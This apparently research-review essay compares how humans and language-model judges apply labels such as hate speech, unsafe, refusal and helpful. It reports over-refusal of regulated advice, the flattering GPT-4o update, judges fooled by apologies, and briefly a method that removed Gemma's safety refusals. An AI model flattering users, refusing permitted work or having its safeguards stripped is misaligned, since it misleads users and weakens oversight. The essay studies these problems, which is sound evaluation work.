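A rater who flags more comments as hateful may have a lower threshold or may draw the boundary of hatefulness somewhere else. The number of flagged comments doesn't show which. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol separate the two with a form of the Rasch model. They applied it to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions run from mild to severe: whether the comment is respectful, whether it insults a group, whether it dehumanises the group, and whether it calls for mass killing. The tenth is whether the comment contains hate speech.

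The many-facet Rasch model describes how a rater chooses between two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

$$\ln \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - (\delta_i + \alpha_j + \tau_k)$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that rater $j$, answering question $i$ about comment $n$, gives answer $k$. Higher answers are more hateful. The left-hand side is therefore the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks answer $k$ over the one just below it. Four quantities determine those odds:

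- $\theta_n$ is how hateful the comment is.
- $\delta_i$ is how much hatefulness the question demands. Many nasty comments count as disrespectful and few call for mass killing, so the question about killing has a much larger $\delta$.
- $\alpha_j$ is the rater's threshold. Sachdeva and Boudol call it severity, but a high value means that the rater is *less* ready to flag a comment.
- $\tau_k$ is how large a step it is from answer $k-1$ to answer $k$.

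Suppose a rater with $\alpha = 0$ is equally likely to choose "agree" or "strongly agree", so the right-hand side is zero. For a rater with $\alpha = -0.5$, the right-hand side is 0.5. This rater's odds of choosing "strongly agree" over "agree" are $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 to 1, so they choose it 62% of the time.

The model is deliberately rigid. Each comment has one level of hatefulness for all raters, and raters can differ from each other only by a constant. If the ratings don't fit the model, this suggests that raters differ in more than their thresholds.

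### Nine models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same ten questions. They first fitted the Rasch model to the language models' answers alone, on 5,990 comments, and compared the resulting hatefulness scores with those from people. The two rankings correlated at 0.916. People and models therefore largely agree on which comments are more hateful, which is a substantial part of sharing a concept.

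The researchers then compared thresholds by fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at their values from the human data and estimating only how the language models used the scale. This analysis used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person. GPT-5.4 was closest, with $\alpha$ at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, at −1.27. In the example above, GPT-5.4 would choose "strongly agree" about 54% of the time and Llama about 78%.

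If that were the whole difference, users could correct it by moving a cut-off. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this by adding a term, $\mu_{ij}$, that lets a model's threshold vary from question to question:

$$\ln \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - (\delta_i + \alpha_j + \mu_{ij} + \tau_k)$$

Nine models and ten questions give 90 such terms, and 30 differed significantly from zero. The significance markers start at a lenient p < 0.1, at which about nine terms would appear significant by chance. A joint test of all 90 terms makes it implausible that chance explains the whole pattern.

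The direction of the terms is more informative than their number. For the direct question about hate speech, the term was negative for all nine models, so they applied the overall label more readily than their general thresholds would predict. For dehumanising, violence and genocide, the terms were mostly positive, so the models were generally more reluctant than expected to apply those labels. A single threshold change can't correct errors in both directions.

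The table shows agreement on five of the ten questions. The first two columns use Krippendorff's alpha and the last uses a weighted kappa against the median human answer, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Question | Among people | Among models | Each model with the median person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
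| Dehumanise | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Hate speech | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The models agreed with one another more on "hate speech" than on almost any other question, but their agreement with people was the lowest of the ten questions. The models seem to share a broader idea of hate speech than people do. Careless raters or unclear comments are less likely explanations, because it is hard to see how they would produce both results.

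Two comments illustrate the difference on the severe questions. One uses profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people rated it as dehumanising its target, but only two of the nine models did. The other speaks of violence against disabled people. About 88% of people and the same share of models rated it as violent, but 75% of people also rated it as calling for genocide, compared with one model.

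The genocide question is whether the comment calls for "the deliberate killing of a large group of people". If the comment describes violence without calling for mass killing, the models applied the wording correctly and most of the people didn't. People may have used the question to express how appalling they found the comment.

Literal reading doesn't explain how the models apply the overall hate speech label. The question defined hate speech as hostile, malicious language that targets people because of innate characteristics. Sachdeva and Boudol looked at the largest disagreements and concluded that the models tend to apply the label whenever negative language appears near the name of a group. They suspect safety training is responsible but didn't test that.

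The models' thresholds also depended on the group under attack. All nine were more likely to flag comments about Muslims than their general thresholds would predict, and they were generally less likely to flag comments about gay people. Nothing in the rubric called for treating the two groups differently. Reversing the order of the questions, so that the genocide question came first, made most models less likely to flag comments, but the effect was significant only for the four least capable.

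More capable models may be closer to people. Across a wider set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to have higher thresholds (correlation 0.52). The cause is unclear because capability also varies with release date and training method.

### Hostility to a group and criticism of a policy

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, found a similar habit in a study on detecting hostility to immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Raters had to distinguish opposition to immigration policy from attacks on immigrants, often in short, sarcastic comments.

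In a pilot, people who answered one overall question agreed only slightly better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18). The researchers therefore split it into two questions. The first asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and the second asked whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, for example through stereotypes or by blaming them for social problems. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Six crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 all answered both questions. The crowdworkers still disagreed at times, mostly on the second question.

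Hakimi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 a single overall question and compared the results by topic. With the single question, GPT-5.2 flagged comments about welfare and economic competition 29 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did. With two questions that asked about the parts separately, the gap was less than 1 point. For comments about Islam, GPT-5.2 went from flagging 21 points more often than people did to 3 points less often. The researchers' explanation is that with the single question, GPT-5.2 could answer yes just because a comment combined words about immigration with a negative tone. Sachdeva and Boudol suspected something very similar about "hate speech". If the explanation is right, part of the apparent difference in meaning came from how the question was asked.

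Qwen3.5 improved less than GPT-5.2. Under the two questions, GPT-5.2 matched the human rate on comments that used metaphors to reject immigrants, while Qwen3.5 exceeded it by 36 points. However, this topic had only 22 comments.

Under every approach, both models flagged comments about border control far more often than people did, by 45 to 63 points depending on the model and the prompt. The topic was too small to affect the overall results much, but it is close to the boundary the study set out to draw. The models may be mistaking border vocabulary for hostility. But the second question lists "deportation rhetoric" as a form of negative portrayal, so someone reading it strictly might also flag a demand to close the border and send people back. Hakimi and colleagues say experts would need to review the contested topics to separate real errors from defensible readings.

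The researchers asked one subject expert to relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowdworkers' answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowdworkers had been unanimous. Corrected for chance, the expert's agreement with individual crowdworkers (0.65) was higher than the crowdworkers' agreement with each other (0.47). The majority label was therefore a reasonable standard here, though the researchers had screened these workers more carefully than most studies do.

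### Violence and regulated advice

For chatbot replies, the subject seems to matter even more. After their six judges had scored the requests, Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked them six yes-or-no questions about each of GPT-4o-mini's replies, including whether it was safe. For English replies to the violent requests, the judges' chance-corrected agreement on safety was 0.60. For replies that gave regulated advice or made decisions about people, it was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, although raw agreement was still 74%.

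Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for much of this disagreement. It called most of the advice and decision replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges usually called them safe. Six judges form 15 pairs, 10 of which don't include Haiku. If the other five judges had agreed on every reply, raw agreement would have been at least 67%, which is not far below the actual figure.

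Haiku's explanation suggests that it treated giving the advice as a violation, however good the advice was, while the other judges seem to have looked for danger in the content. Published standards differ in the same way. MLCommons accepts financial advice with a disclaimer, while Bloomberg makes no such exception. If a rubric's only question is "Is the response safe?", each judge has to choose between those standards. Haiku's safety verdicts were fairly consistent. When the researchers rewrote replies in ten styles while keeping the content, its verdicts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.65 across the versions, higher than any other judge's.

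Other judges were less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the Hindi translation of one reply unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked the warning too. It also sometimes described a safety problem in its comments on another question, such as helpfulness, and still marked the reply safe. A different understanding of "unsafe" can't explain those discrepancies, because the judge had identified the problem but didn't reflect it in the label.

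The contrast between violence and advice arises partly because GPT-4o-mini mostly met the violent requests with refusals or standard disclaimers and hardly ever refused the others. Judges can easily agree that a refusal to help with a stabbing is safe, but the study doesn't show how well they would agree about replies that gave partial help with violence. It also had no human labels, so it can't show whether people would agree with Haiku or with the other five judges.

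### People and models on the same material

Jo and Wojcieszak compared three kinds of rater on 19,422 YouTube videos from a pool they had selected as potentially harmful. Their experts were ten communication students extensively trained in the labelling scheme. Three crowdworkers, from a group of 544, rated each video. GPT-4-Turbo saw 15 still images from each video, along with the title, description and transcript. The rows below don't add up to 100% because some videos had disappeared or had no majority label.

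| Rater | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Trained students | 77.8% | 17.0% |
| Crowdworkers | 65.2% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.0% | 40.3% |

Here GPT-4-Turbo flagged less than people did, whereas models flagged more than people for hate speech, so models don't have a lower threshold for every kind of harm. The scheme's broad definition of harm may be part of the reason GPT-4-Turbo flagged less. The students most often chose clickbait as the harm, while GPT-4-Turbo and the crowdworkers most often chose false information. Training with sample videos may have taught the students to call an exaggerated title harmful. GPT-4-Turbo did so less often, even though its prompt listed clickbait as a harm.

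GPT-4-Turbo nevertheless agreed with the students more than the crowdworkers did. It scored 0.70 against the students' labels, while the crowdworkers scored 0.52 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The crowdworkers also hardly agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.21. They took a median of 18 minutes to label 25 videos, or about 44 seconds each. Their labels probably reflect haste more than a different idea of harm, and a study that used them as its only human standard would have learned almost nothing about GPT-4-Turbo.

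The best evidence that people and models can share the meaning of a rubric term comes from political texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean took one concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 published studies, and 100 texts for each concept. They were doctoral students with training in political science, and they labelled all the texts themselves and had 13 models label them using the same codebooks.

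On the seven concepts where the three coders agreed best, their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.61. Every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, agreed with the coders at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven concepts, the coders' agreement with each other fell to 0.28. The same models' agreement with the coders fell to between 0.29 and 0.44, which was still at least as high as the coders' agreement with each other. On both groups of concepts, crowdworkers agreed with the coders less than the models did.

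Raters who share a concept should also struggle with the same cases. Nakamura, Tan and Yean tested this by setting aside one coder at a time. On the concepts with better agreement, the models matched the third coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders gave a text the same label, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. Some decline is expected, because the third coder's label is less predictable on a text that divides people. But the models also disagreed with *each other* about three times as much on texts that divided the coders, and this measure of disagreement doesn't use the human labels. The models mostly agreed with people on texts that people found easy, whereas they should often have disagreed there if they had drawn a concept's boundary somewhere else.

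This result deserves a good deal of weight because the study covers many concepts and models, gives models and people the same instructions, and compares how well models agree with people to how well people agree with one another. It is also evidence against generalizing from Cong and colleagues' finding that judges and experts had trouble with different news summaries.

It is less certain how far the finding extends to harm. Harm was not one of the 14 concepts, and safety training has no obvious effect on how a chatbot identifies negative campaigning. The coders knew political science but had no practice with the codebooks and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a team trained on the codebooks might have agreed more often and set a higher standard. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the codebooks, which might have made them easier for models to follow. However, the main findings held when the researchers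 repeated the analysis with original codebooks from three of the studies.

Brown and colleagues found something similar for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness when they compared three models with individual human raters across four datasets. How much people disagreed about a text was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with a rater. The rater's gender, race and education made little difference, and no group agreed most with the models in every dataset. The main finding is partly arithmetic, since a model can't agree with everyone when people disagree. But it still counts against the suspicion that models have adopted one demographic group's idea of what is offensive.

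Some studies of harm itself also report good agreement. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two model judges scored 80 texts, a mix of replies and models' reasoning, on twenty safety principles. With the scores converted to safe or unsafe, chance-corrected agreement between judges and people was 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for replies. The judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

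For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators and GPT-4o labelled 3,000 outputs in South Asian languages on South Asian topics as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The annotators' guidelines contained the same definitions and examples as GPT-4o's prompt, and agreement averaged 0.64. Treating near misses more leniently raised it only to 0.67. *IndicSafe* takes this as a sign that many of the differences came from borderline cases, but such a small rise is weak evidence for that.

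Agreement was much lower in *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots as counsellors. Two experts in the field and a model judged whether about 90 replies were harmful. Raw agreement was between 78% and 87%, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.33 to 0.39. If most of the replies were harmful, that would explain part of the gap. The study also dropped replies that an expert marked as neutral, which probably removed some borderline cases. Harm in counselling may be harder to recognise than a bomb recipe, because a reply can hurt a client by agreeing too readily or by missing a hint.

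Researchers can also tune a judge towards human labels before they report how well it agrees with them. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), three people judged whether 225 replies showed an understanding of the safety concerns involved, and a majority said yes for 66.2% of them. GPT-4.1 assessed the same replies, and the researchers needed a harm threshold to turn its assessments into yes or no. A threshold of 3 gave a yes rate of 62.7% and a threshold of 4 gave 56.9%, so the researchers chose 3, which was closer to the human rate. This is a sensible way to calibrate a judge, but the rates are similar partly because of the chosen threshold, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4.1 had the same threshold as people to begin with.

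Reported agreement among models can look too high for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.70 among models and 0.62 among crowdworkers on the election posts. Both figures come from combinations of raters selected because they agreed well, so neither shows how well typical models or crowdworkers agree.

### When an apology looks like safety

A judge could rate a reply as safe just because it apologises, since chatbots tend to apologise when they refuse a dangerous request. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested for this by adding an apology to a reply and changing nothing else. In one of their examples, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The original reply supplies them. The altered one begins "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then supplies the same tweets.

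Eleven model judges compared pairs of replies that contained the same misinformation, one of them with an apology, and chose the safer reply or called a tie. A tie is the right answer because the misinformation is the same. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic reply by a net 97% (wins minus losses), and GPT-4o preferred it by a net 83%. Nine of the 11 judges clearly favored the apology. Command R favored the reply without it by a net 49%, and the larger Command R Plus was nearly neutral. Command R's result would be hard to explain if the judges were simply applying a shared idea of safety in which apologies count for something.

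The effect was smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models, as they would in a real evaluation. Adding apologies to all of one model's replies shifted its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. The judges were all models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected. The test compared the judges' verdicts with the right answers rather than with people's verdicts, and people may have a milder form of the same weakness.

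Added wording sometimes changes the correct label. A disclaimer changes it for financial advice under MLCommons' rule, but an apology doesn't change it for the chemtrail tweets. A judge needs a rubric that specifies whether added wording can change the label, and "choose the safer reply" alone doesn't specify that.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also measured how well each judge agreed with human raters on the unaltered pairs, and found that judges with higher agreement weren't consistently better at ignoring the added wording. To catch a judge that merely looks for apologies, a test set would need many replies that apologise and then comply, and many safe replies that contain no apology.

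## Refusal and partial compliance

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. It seems the easiest of the four rubric terms to apply, because a rater needs only the request and the reply, whereas judging harm or honesty often takes knowledge of the world. But a chatbot can fail to do what a user asks in many ways, and raters differ over how many of them to call refusals. The retirement question could get any of these replies:

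- An outright refusal: "I won't help with investment decisions."
- An admission of inability: "I can't see the company's accounts, so I can't judge it."
- A request for clarification: "How old are you, and what other savings do you have?"
- A deflection: a short history of the stock market that never mentions the user's savings.
- A safe partial answer: an explanation of the danger of holding a single share, without a recommendation.
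- An answer that declines and then helps: "I cannot give financial advice", followed by the same explanation.

The retirement reply is of the last kind. It gives the user exactly as much help as the safe partial answer and differs from it by one sentence. A rater who looks for a stated refusal will call only one of the two a refusal, while a rater who looks at how much help the user gets has to treat them alike.

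### Cannot and should not

Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, defined refusal very broadly, as any reply in which the model declines an instruction or fails to carry it out fully. That covers all six replies above. They sorted refusals into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" refusals concern matters such as the law, privacy, sexual or violent content, and the developer's own instructions. "Cannot" refusals include those where the model can't produce images, the question has a false premise, or the user asks for a bug fix without supplying the program. Earlier collections mostly covered "should not" refusals, but "cannot" refusals also matter because a model that admits it can't do something is less likely to make up an answer.

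The categories overlap. If a user asks a text-only model for a pornographic picture, the model both can't and shouldn't produce it. Von Recum and colleagues concluded that somebody can always construct a request that fits several categories, so they let raters choose more than one. They also left out a category for ethical objections, because model refusals included ethical appeals alongside so many other reasons.

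For most of the about 8,600 human-labelled examples, GPT-4o proposed the categories and one person checked them. Before using the examples to train and test classifiers, the researchers removed replies that weren't refusals, because they thought earlier work had already dealt with telling refusals from other replies. Later studies suggest that this problem was less settled than they thought.

The distinction between "cannot" and "should not" seems to correspond to something inside models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's internal activity differed between ordinary requests and requests it ought to turn down. They then removed the difference associated with safety from Gemma-2-9B as it wrote its replies. When given requests it had previously refused, Gemma no longer refused to write hate speech or assist with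 crimes, but it still turned down between 34% and 45% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities, or addressed to it as if it were a person. This evidence concerns how models refuse rather than how raters use the word, but it is a reason to use more than one label for refusals.

### What the reply does, why, and how

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, published a taxonomy in August 2026 that draws on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. When people refuse a request, they usually protect the other person's feelings with an apology or an excuse. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether chatbots do the same, so they needed to separate the refusal from its wording. Their taxonomy has three layers:

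1. The action: full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance.
2. The reason given for non-compliance: none, a lack of ability, the model's own rules, or ethics.
3. The wording: whether the non-compliance is explicit or implicit, and which of 11 further features it has, such as an apology.

For the first layer, raters ignore what the chatbot says it will do and judge only whether it did the task. The chatbot that said it could not respond and then wrote the chemtrail tweets would count as fully compliant. One feature in the third layer is an "executed alternative", where the model doesn't do the task but provides something else useful.

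The retirement reply is hard to place even in this scheme. It is partial compliance if the explanation of risk is a recognisable part of what the user asked for, and non-compliance with an executed alternative if the explanation is something different. A good answer to "should I do this?" would normally include the risks, which favours partial compliance, but the user wanted a decision and didn't get one. Under the codebook, raters must first work out the exact task, which is unclear from the user's question. A rater who chose non-compliance would probably record no reason, because "I cannot give financial advice" doesn't explain why not.

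Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies to harmful requests, then settled their few disagreements. GPT-5.5 labelled the same replies, using a prompt adapted from the codebook and 25 worked examples. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each layer and for three of the features. Rows below the first cover only the 77 replies the researchers classed as non-compliant.

| What the rater labels | Between the two people | GPT-5.5 with the settled human label |
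|---|---|---|
| Action | 1.000 | 0.857 |
| Reason | 1.000 | 0.860 |
| Wording: explicit or implicit | 0.820 | 0.882 |
| Wording: apology | 1.000 | 0.925 |
| Wording: executed alternative | 0.959 | 0.605 |
| Wording: suggestion that implies criticism | 1.000 | 0.585 |

The two people had written the codebook and practised on three rounds of examples, so their agreement is a best case. Still, it shows that people can learn to apply these distinctions almost identically. GPT-5.5 came close on the action and the reason. Apart from one very rare feature, it did worst on the last two rows.

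The retirement reply is hard to classify because it includes an executed alternative, which isn't unusual. GPT-5.5 found one in 39% of non-compliant replies from 16 chatbots. The last row covers replies that propose a better course of action and imply that the user's request was wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers tried as a second judge, identified only 6 of the 20 such replies that people had found. It labelled the other 14 as offering or supplying an alternative, so it seems to have detected the proposal but not the implied criticism.

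### Clear cases and a yes-or-no choice

Agreement is much higher when raters only have to say yes or no and most of the cases are clear. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues sent four chatbots harmful requests with parts translated into Chinese or Spanish. Two judges answered two separate questions about each reply. The first was whether it refused, which included deflecting or giving a safety warning instead of the requested content. The second was whether it showed unsafe compliance, meaning it supplied useful content for carrying out the harmful request.

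To check the judges, two people labelled 185 of the replies without seeing the judges' labels or which chatbot had written each reply. Someone then settled the few unresolved labels, and the researchers compared each judge's labels with the final set. The figures are again Cohen's kappa.

| Question | Between the two people | Claude Haiku 5.5 with the human reference | Qwen3.8 Flash with the human reference |
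|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.946 | 0.921 | 0.946 |
| Unsafe compliance | 0.963 | 0.780 | 0.755 |

The judges agreed with the human reference on refusal about as well as the two people agreed with each other. They did worse on unsafe compliance, although the people found that question no harder. Judged against the reference, Claude wrongly labelled six replies unsafe and Qwen seven, while each missed only one unsafe reply. This suggests that the judges had a lower threshold than the people for counting content as useful and harmful.

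The gap depends on only a few replies, though. Claude matched the human reference on 182 of 185 refusal labels and 178 of 185 unsafe-compliance labels, and the uncertainty ranges for the two kappas overlap.

A larger pilot gives better evidence that agreement differs between the two questions. On 2,376 replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges' kappa was 0.955 for refusal but 0.471 for unsafe compliance. Qwen flagged 147 of the 152 replies that Claude had called unsafe, plus another 266, which is consistent with Qwen having a lower threshold. The disagreements on refusal were few and evenly balanced, with 25 in one direction and 24 in the other.

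These results probably overstate how well model judges and human raters agree on what "refusal" means. The requests were plainly harmful, so a chatbot had little reason to ask for clarification or say it was unable to help, and one of the four chatbots refused at least 97% of the time in every combination of languages. The definition also counted deflections as refusals, which settled an important kind of borderline case in advance.

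### Replies that divide people

Harmless requests produce more of the difficult replies. Joad and colleagues collected replies to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar. Three of the researchers labelled each reply as a refusal or not. They compared their labels with those of WildGuard, a safety classifier that also detects refusals. On the 401 replies where all three agreed, WildGuard gave the same label 96.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.93.

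The human raters disagreed on the remaining 11% or so of replies. When Joad and colleagues included these replies and used the majority label, WildGuard's raw agreement fell to 89.5%. For agreement to fall that far, WildGuard's label must have matched the minority label on more than half of the disputed replies.

One of those replies was to a question about getting rid of bed bugs. The chatbot said it couldn't give specific pest control advice because it was an AI, then offered general information. The retirement reply had almost the same form. Another user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the chatbot asked what food the friend liked. WildGuard classified both the bed bug reply and the dinner reply as refusals.

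Joad and colleagues describe such replies as ambiguous cases of partial compliance, not systematic errors by the classifier. The pattern of agreement supports this reading and suggests that the human raters weren't disagreeing at random. Two of the three agreed with each other on 95.3% of all replies, but each agreed with the third on only 89.7%. WildGuard agreed with that third rater on 94.9%, and with the other two on 88.0% and 90.0%. The third rater and WildGuard seem to have used roughly the same definition of "refusal", and the other two raters seem to have used a different one.

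A smaller study found errors in the same direction. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the majority label of three people with that of three safety classifiers, including WildGuard, on 50 replies. The majority labels matched on 45 replies (kappa 0.80), including all 39 on which the people were unanimous. In the other five, the classifiers' majority label was "refusal", but two of the three people had labeled the reply as not a refusal.

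Two of the five replies declined requests for things that don't exist (Sherlock Holmes's medical records and the GPS coordinates of Wonderland). Under the human raters' guidelines, reporting that a request is impossible isn't a refusal. The classifiers used their own standard prompts, so they may have applied a different definition. The human raters disagreed with each other even though they had the guidelines.

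Published definitions conflict on these kinds of reply. The table compares the two taxonomies with Howard and colleagues' guidelines. Some entries apply a definition to a case its authors don't discuss.

| Reply | 2024 taxonomy | 2026 taxonomy | Guidelines for the 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the task is impossible | Refusal | Non-compliance | Not a refusal |
| Asks for missing information | Refusal | Non-compliance | Unclear |
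| Gives a safe partial answer | Refusal | Partial compliance | Not a refusal |
| Declines, then helps with something else | Refusal | Non-compliance | Refusal |

### Graders that stop using a label

With a middle category, raters no longer have to force partial answers into "refusal" or "compliance", but some models use it for almost everything that isn't a refusal. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight models grade two sets of 900 replies to adversarial requests with four labels: refuse, evasive, comply and gibberish. An evasive reply neither refuses nor provides the harmful information. These are the labels that two of the graders gave the second set.

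| Grader | Refuse | Evasive | Comply | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |

Llama never used the label "comply". Of the 128 replies that Gemini labelled that way, Llama called 96 evasive and 32 refusals. The two graders still agreed on 78.0% of the set, because Gemini labelled most of the replies refusals and Llama gave most of those the same label. A grader that labelled every reply a refusal would have agreed with Gemini on 71.6%. The attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that get harmful compliance, would have been zero by Llama's labels.

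In the first set, Llama labeled 1.0% of replies as harmful compliance, while the highest grader, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, labeled 24.8%, nearly 25 times as many. The share labeled as anything other than a refusal varied proportionally far less, from 38.4% to 61.4%. The graders therefore disagreed mostly about what the chatbot had done when it didn't refuse.

Bin Safi treats Gemini's labels as a reference point rather than the truth. But human volunteers who labelled samples from both sets also found plenty of compliance, at 27.1% and 28.2% after weighting to represent the full sets. The samples were small (99 and 89 rated replies), but sampling error seems unlikely to explain the gap between those figures and Llama's.

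Three of the eight graders had this problem. All three are models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, which researchers like because they run cheaply on a single machine. Without them, the highest compliance rate was still 2.0 times the lowest on the first set and 2.7 times the lowest on the second.

The rubric may have contributed to the error. It told graders to judge substance, but it also described evasive replies partly by their form, for example as general overviews or disclaimers. The small models seem to have matched the form and missed the harmful content. If so, they relied on a surface feature rather than applying a stricter definition of "comply", though Bin Safi didn't test this explanation by changing the prompt. Researchers can easily detect the problem by counting how often a grader uses each label and, if "comply" is nearly absent, reading some of the replies it labeled evasive.

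Even capable graders need a rule about deflection, where a reply explains how to prevent the harm the user asked how to cause. When Bin Safi ruled that such replies were evasive and not refusals, the share of non-refusals in Claude Opus 5's labels rose by 8.9 percentage points. That ruling and two further rounds of relabelling raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7%, although the replies hadn't changed. The share labelled "comply" only rose from 21.8% to 22.0%.

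The human volunteers had a separate label, "sidestepped", for replies that answered a different question. In the first set, they rated 39 replies that Gemini had called evasive. The main human rater agreed with Gemini on 48.7% of them if "sidestepped" counts as evasive, and on 7.7% if it counts as a refusal. The same rater thought 13 of the 39 had given the user what they asked for, so the rater and Gemini disagree on those 13 however "sidestepped" is counted.

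### What a rater can see

Refusal is probably the easiest of the four terms to observe, at least when the refusal is explicit. On the XSTest replies where human raters agreed, a simple search for stock phrases matched their judgment 90.0% of the time. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of 91 refusals by one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, began "I'm sorry, but I".

The wording of refusals changes over time, though. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A rater who had learned to look for an apology would now miss most refusals from those companies' models.

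Raters can recognise an explicit "no" more easily than they can tell whether a reply delivered what the user asked for. To judge the latter, they have to decide what the task was and, on a technical subject, whether the details would be of any use. Bin Safi didn't check whether the replies labelled "comply" would work in practice. The need for this knowledge may be part of why Zhou and colleagues' judges did worse on unsafe compliance.

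Raters can mean different things by "refusal" even though refusals are easy to observe. Two raters of the bed bug reply could agree that the chatbot said it couldn't give specific advice, that it then gave general information, and that the user got some help. If they still disagree about whether it refused, they aren't disagreeing about the facts of the reply, so by Chalmers's test they mean different things by "refusal". This is harder to establish for "harmful", because raters who disagree may have different beliefs about what a reply would cause.

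People and models agree on the clear cases of refusal, and Li and colleagues' two raters show that people can agree on the rest once they have settled on detailed rules. Without such rules, the choice of definition matters in practice. A developer who used WildGuard's labels to train a chatbot not to refuse harmless requests would also discourage it from asking clarifying questions, such as what food the friend likes.

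## Helpful

If a user asks a chatbot where to take a friend for dinner and it asks what food the friend likes, the user doesn't have a restaurant yet, but the next reply will probably suit the friend better. A rater who grades only the first reply has to decide whether that later benefit counts as help. Such decisions come up more often with "helpful" than with "refusal", because a reply helps a particular person with a particular purpose, and rubrics often specify neither.

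### Correct, complete, preferred and pleasing

A reply can be correct, complete or pleasing without being helpful. Suppose a user spills red wine on a silk shirt an hour before a dinner and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot could correctly describe a method that works overnight, compare eleven methods when the user has no time to read about them, or say that nobody will notice. The most helpful reply may be to suggest wearing something else. A rater who compares the first two replies will prefer one of them, but that preference doesn't show that either would help.

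Published rating instructions mix these qualities in different ways. In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers looked for the kind of help a friend or expert would give. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked machine-learning researchers to score research plans by results: "How useful would the plans be to achieve the research goal" if an average graduate student carried them out?

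In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), crowdworkers were told to choose the conversation that the user would find more satisfying, based on factors including helpfulness, tone and clarity but "excluding task success". A courteous booking assistant that never made the booking could win, though it would be nearly worthless by the standard of Goel and colleagues' question. The judge prompt in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) also asks for the user's likely satisfaction, but it reserves the top score for replies that are specific, complete and ready to use, and gives the lowest to replies that mislead the user or miss an important constraint. Two raters, each perfectly following a different one of these instructions, could therefore disagree about which assistant satisfied the user.

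### The user now, the user later, and the company

The person with the retirement question might have been happiest with "Go ahead", but might be grateful for the warning in twenty years. If a bank runs the chatbot, it may care most about "I cannot give financial advice", because that sentence protects the bank.

OpenAI had trouble with the first two of these interests in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In May, it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought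 the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users may give a reply a thumbs-up for reasons that have little to do with whether it helped them.

Pleasing the user can also conflict with doing the job. *GAUGE* (2026) examines agents that carry out tasks, such as airline customer service, in conversation with simulated users. A human panel rated how satisfying the conversations were. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that scored at least 5 out of 7, and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so a high satisfaction score did not predict success.

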